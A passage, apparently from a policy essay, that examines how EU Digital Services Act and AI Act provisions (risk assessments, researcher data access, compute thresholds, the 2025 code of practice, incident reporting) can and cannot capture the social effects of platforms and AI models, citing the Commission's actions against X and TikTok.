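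| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | The largest platforms give data to regulators and approved researchers | Both |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models document how they trained and tested them | Mechanism |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents | Both |

A platform can meet Article 27 by saying that its feed depends mainly on whom people follow and what they have liked. This helps users understand why they see a post and whether they can change their settings, but it is little help in predicting the feed's effect on an election. Under Article 34, the largest platforms must assess the risks their services pose to elections at least once a year, and before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. This in effect requires a forecast but not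 a randomised trial, so a platform may base its assessment on much weaker evidence. Auditors under Article 37 can check whether the platform did the assessment properly, but they can't observe effects that nobody measured.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act could do the most to improve forecasts. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request data that platforms don't publish to study systemic risks in the EU. The Commission's detailed rules mention the results of a company's own A/B tests as an example of what researchers might request. But Article 40 doesn't give researchers a right to change anyone's feed, so if they need an experiment that the company never ran, they must still persuade it to cooperate or find a way to run the experiment without its help.

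The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of adverts and obstructing researchers' access to public data. A regulator can establish these failures of honesty and disclosure without measuring any effect on society. In February 2026 the Commission considered effects, reaching a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive because of features such as endless scrolling and automatic play. It also said that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features might harm users' well-being. A regulator can show that an assessment was inadequate more easily than it can show how much harm a feature caused.

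The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high-impact capabilities" that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is easy to check and gives a rough idea of what a model can do, but it is a much poorer guide to the model's social effects, because a smaller model in a popular app could affect far more people than a larger one that few people use. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission also consider how many users a model has.

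A voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. It singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Testing a model's abilities is a sensible first step for all four, but the eight-week trial of covert persuasion suggests that such tests can overstate the danger of manipulation.

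The duty to report serious incidents concerns real effects, but it suits sudden harms better than gradual ones. A company can report that its model helped someone attack a hospital's computers. But if millions of people each became slightly lonelier over two years, there would be no incident to report, and nobody would know unless someone had set up a comparison group at the start.
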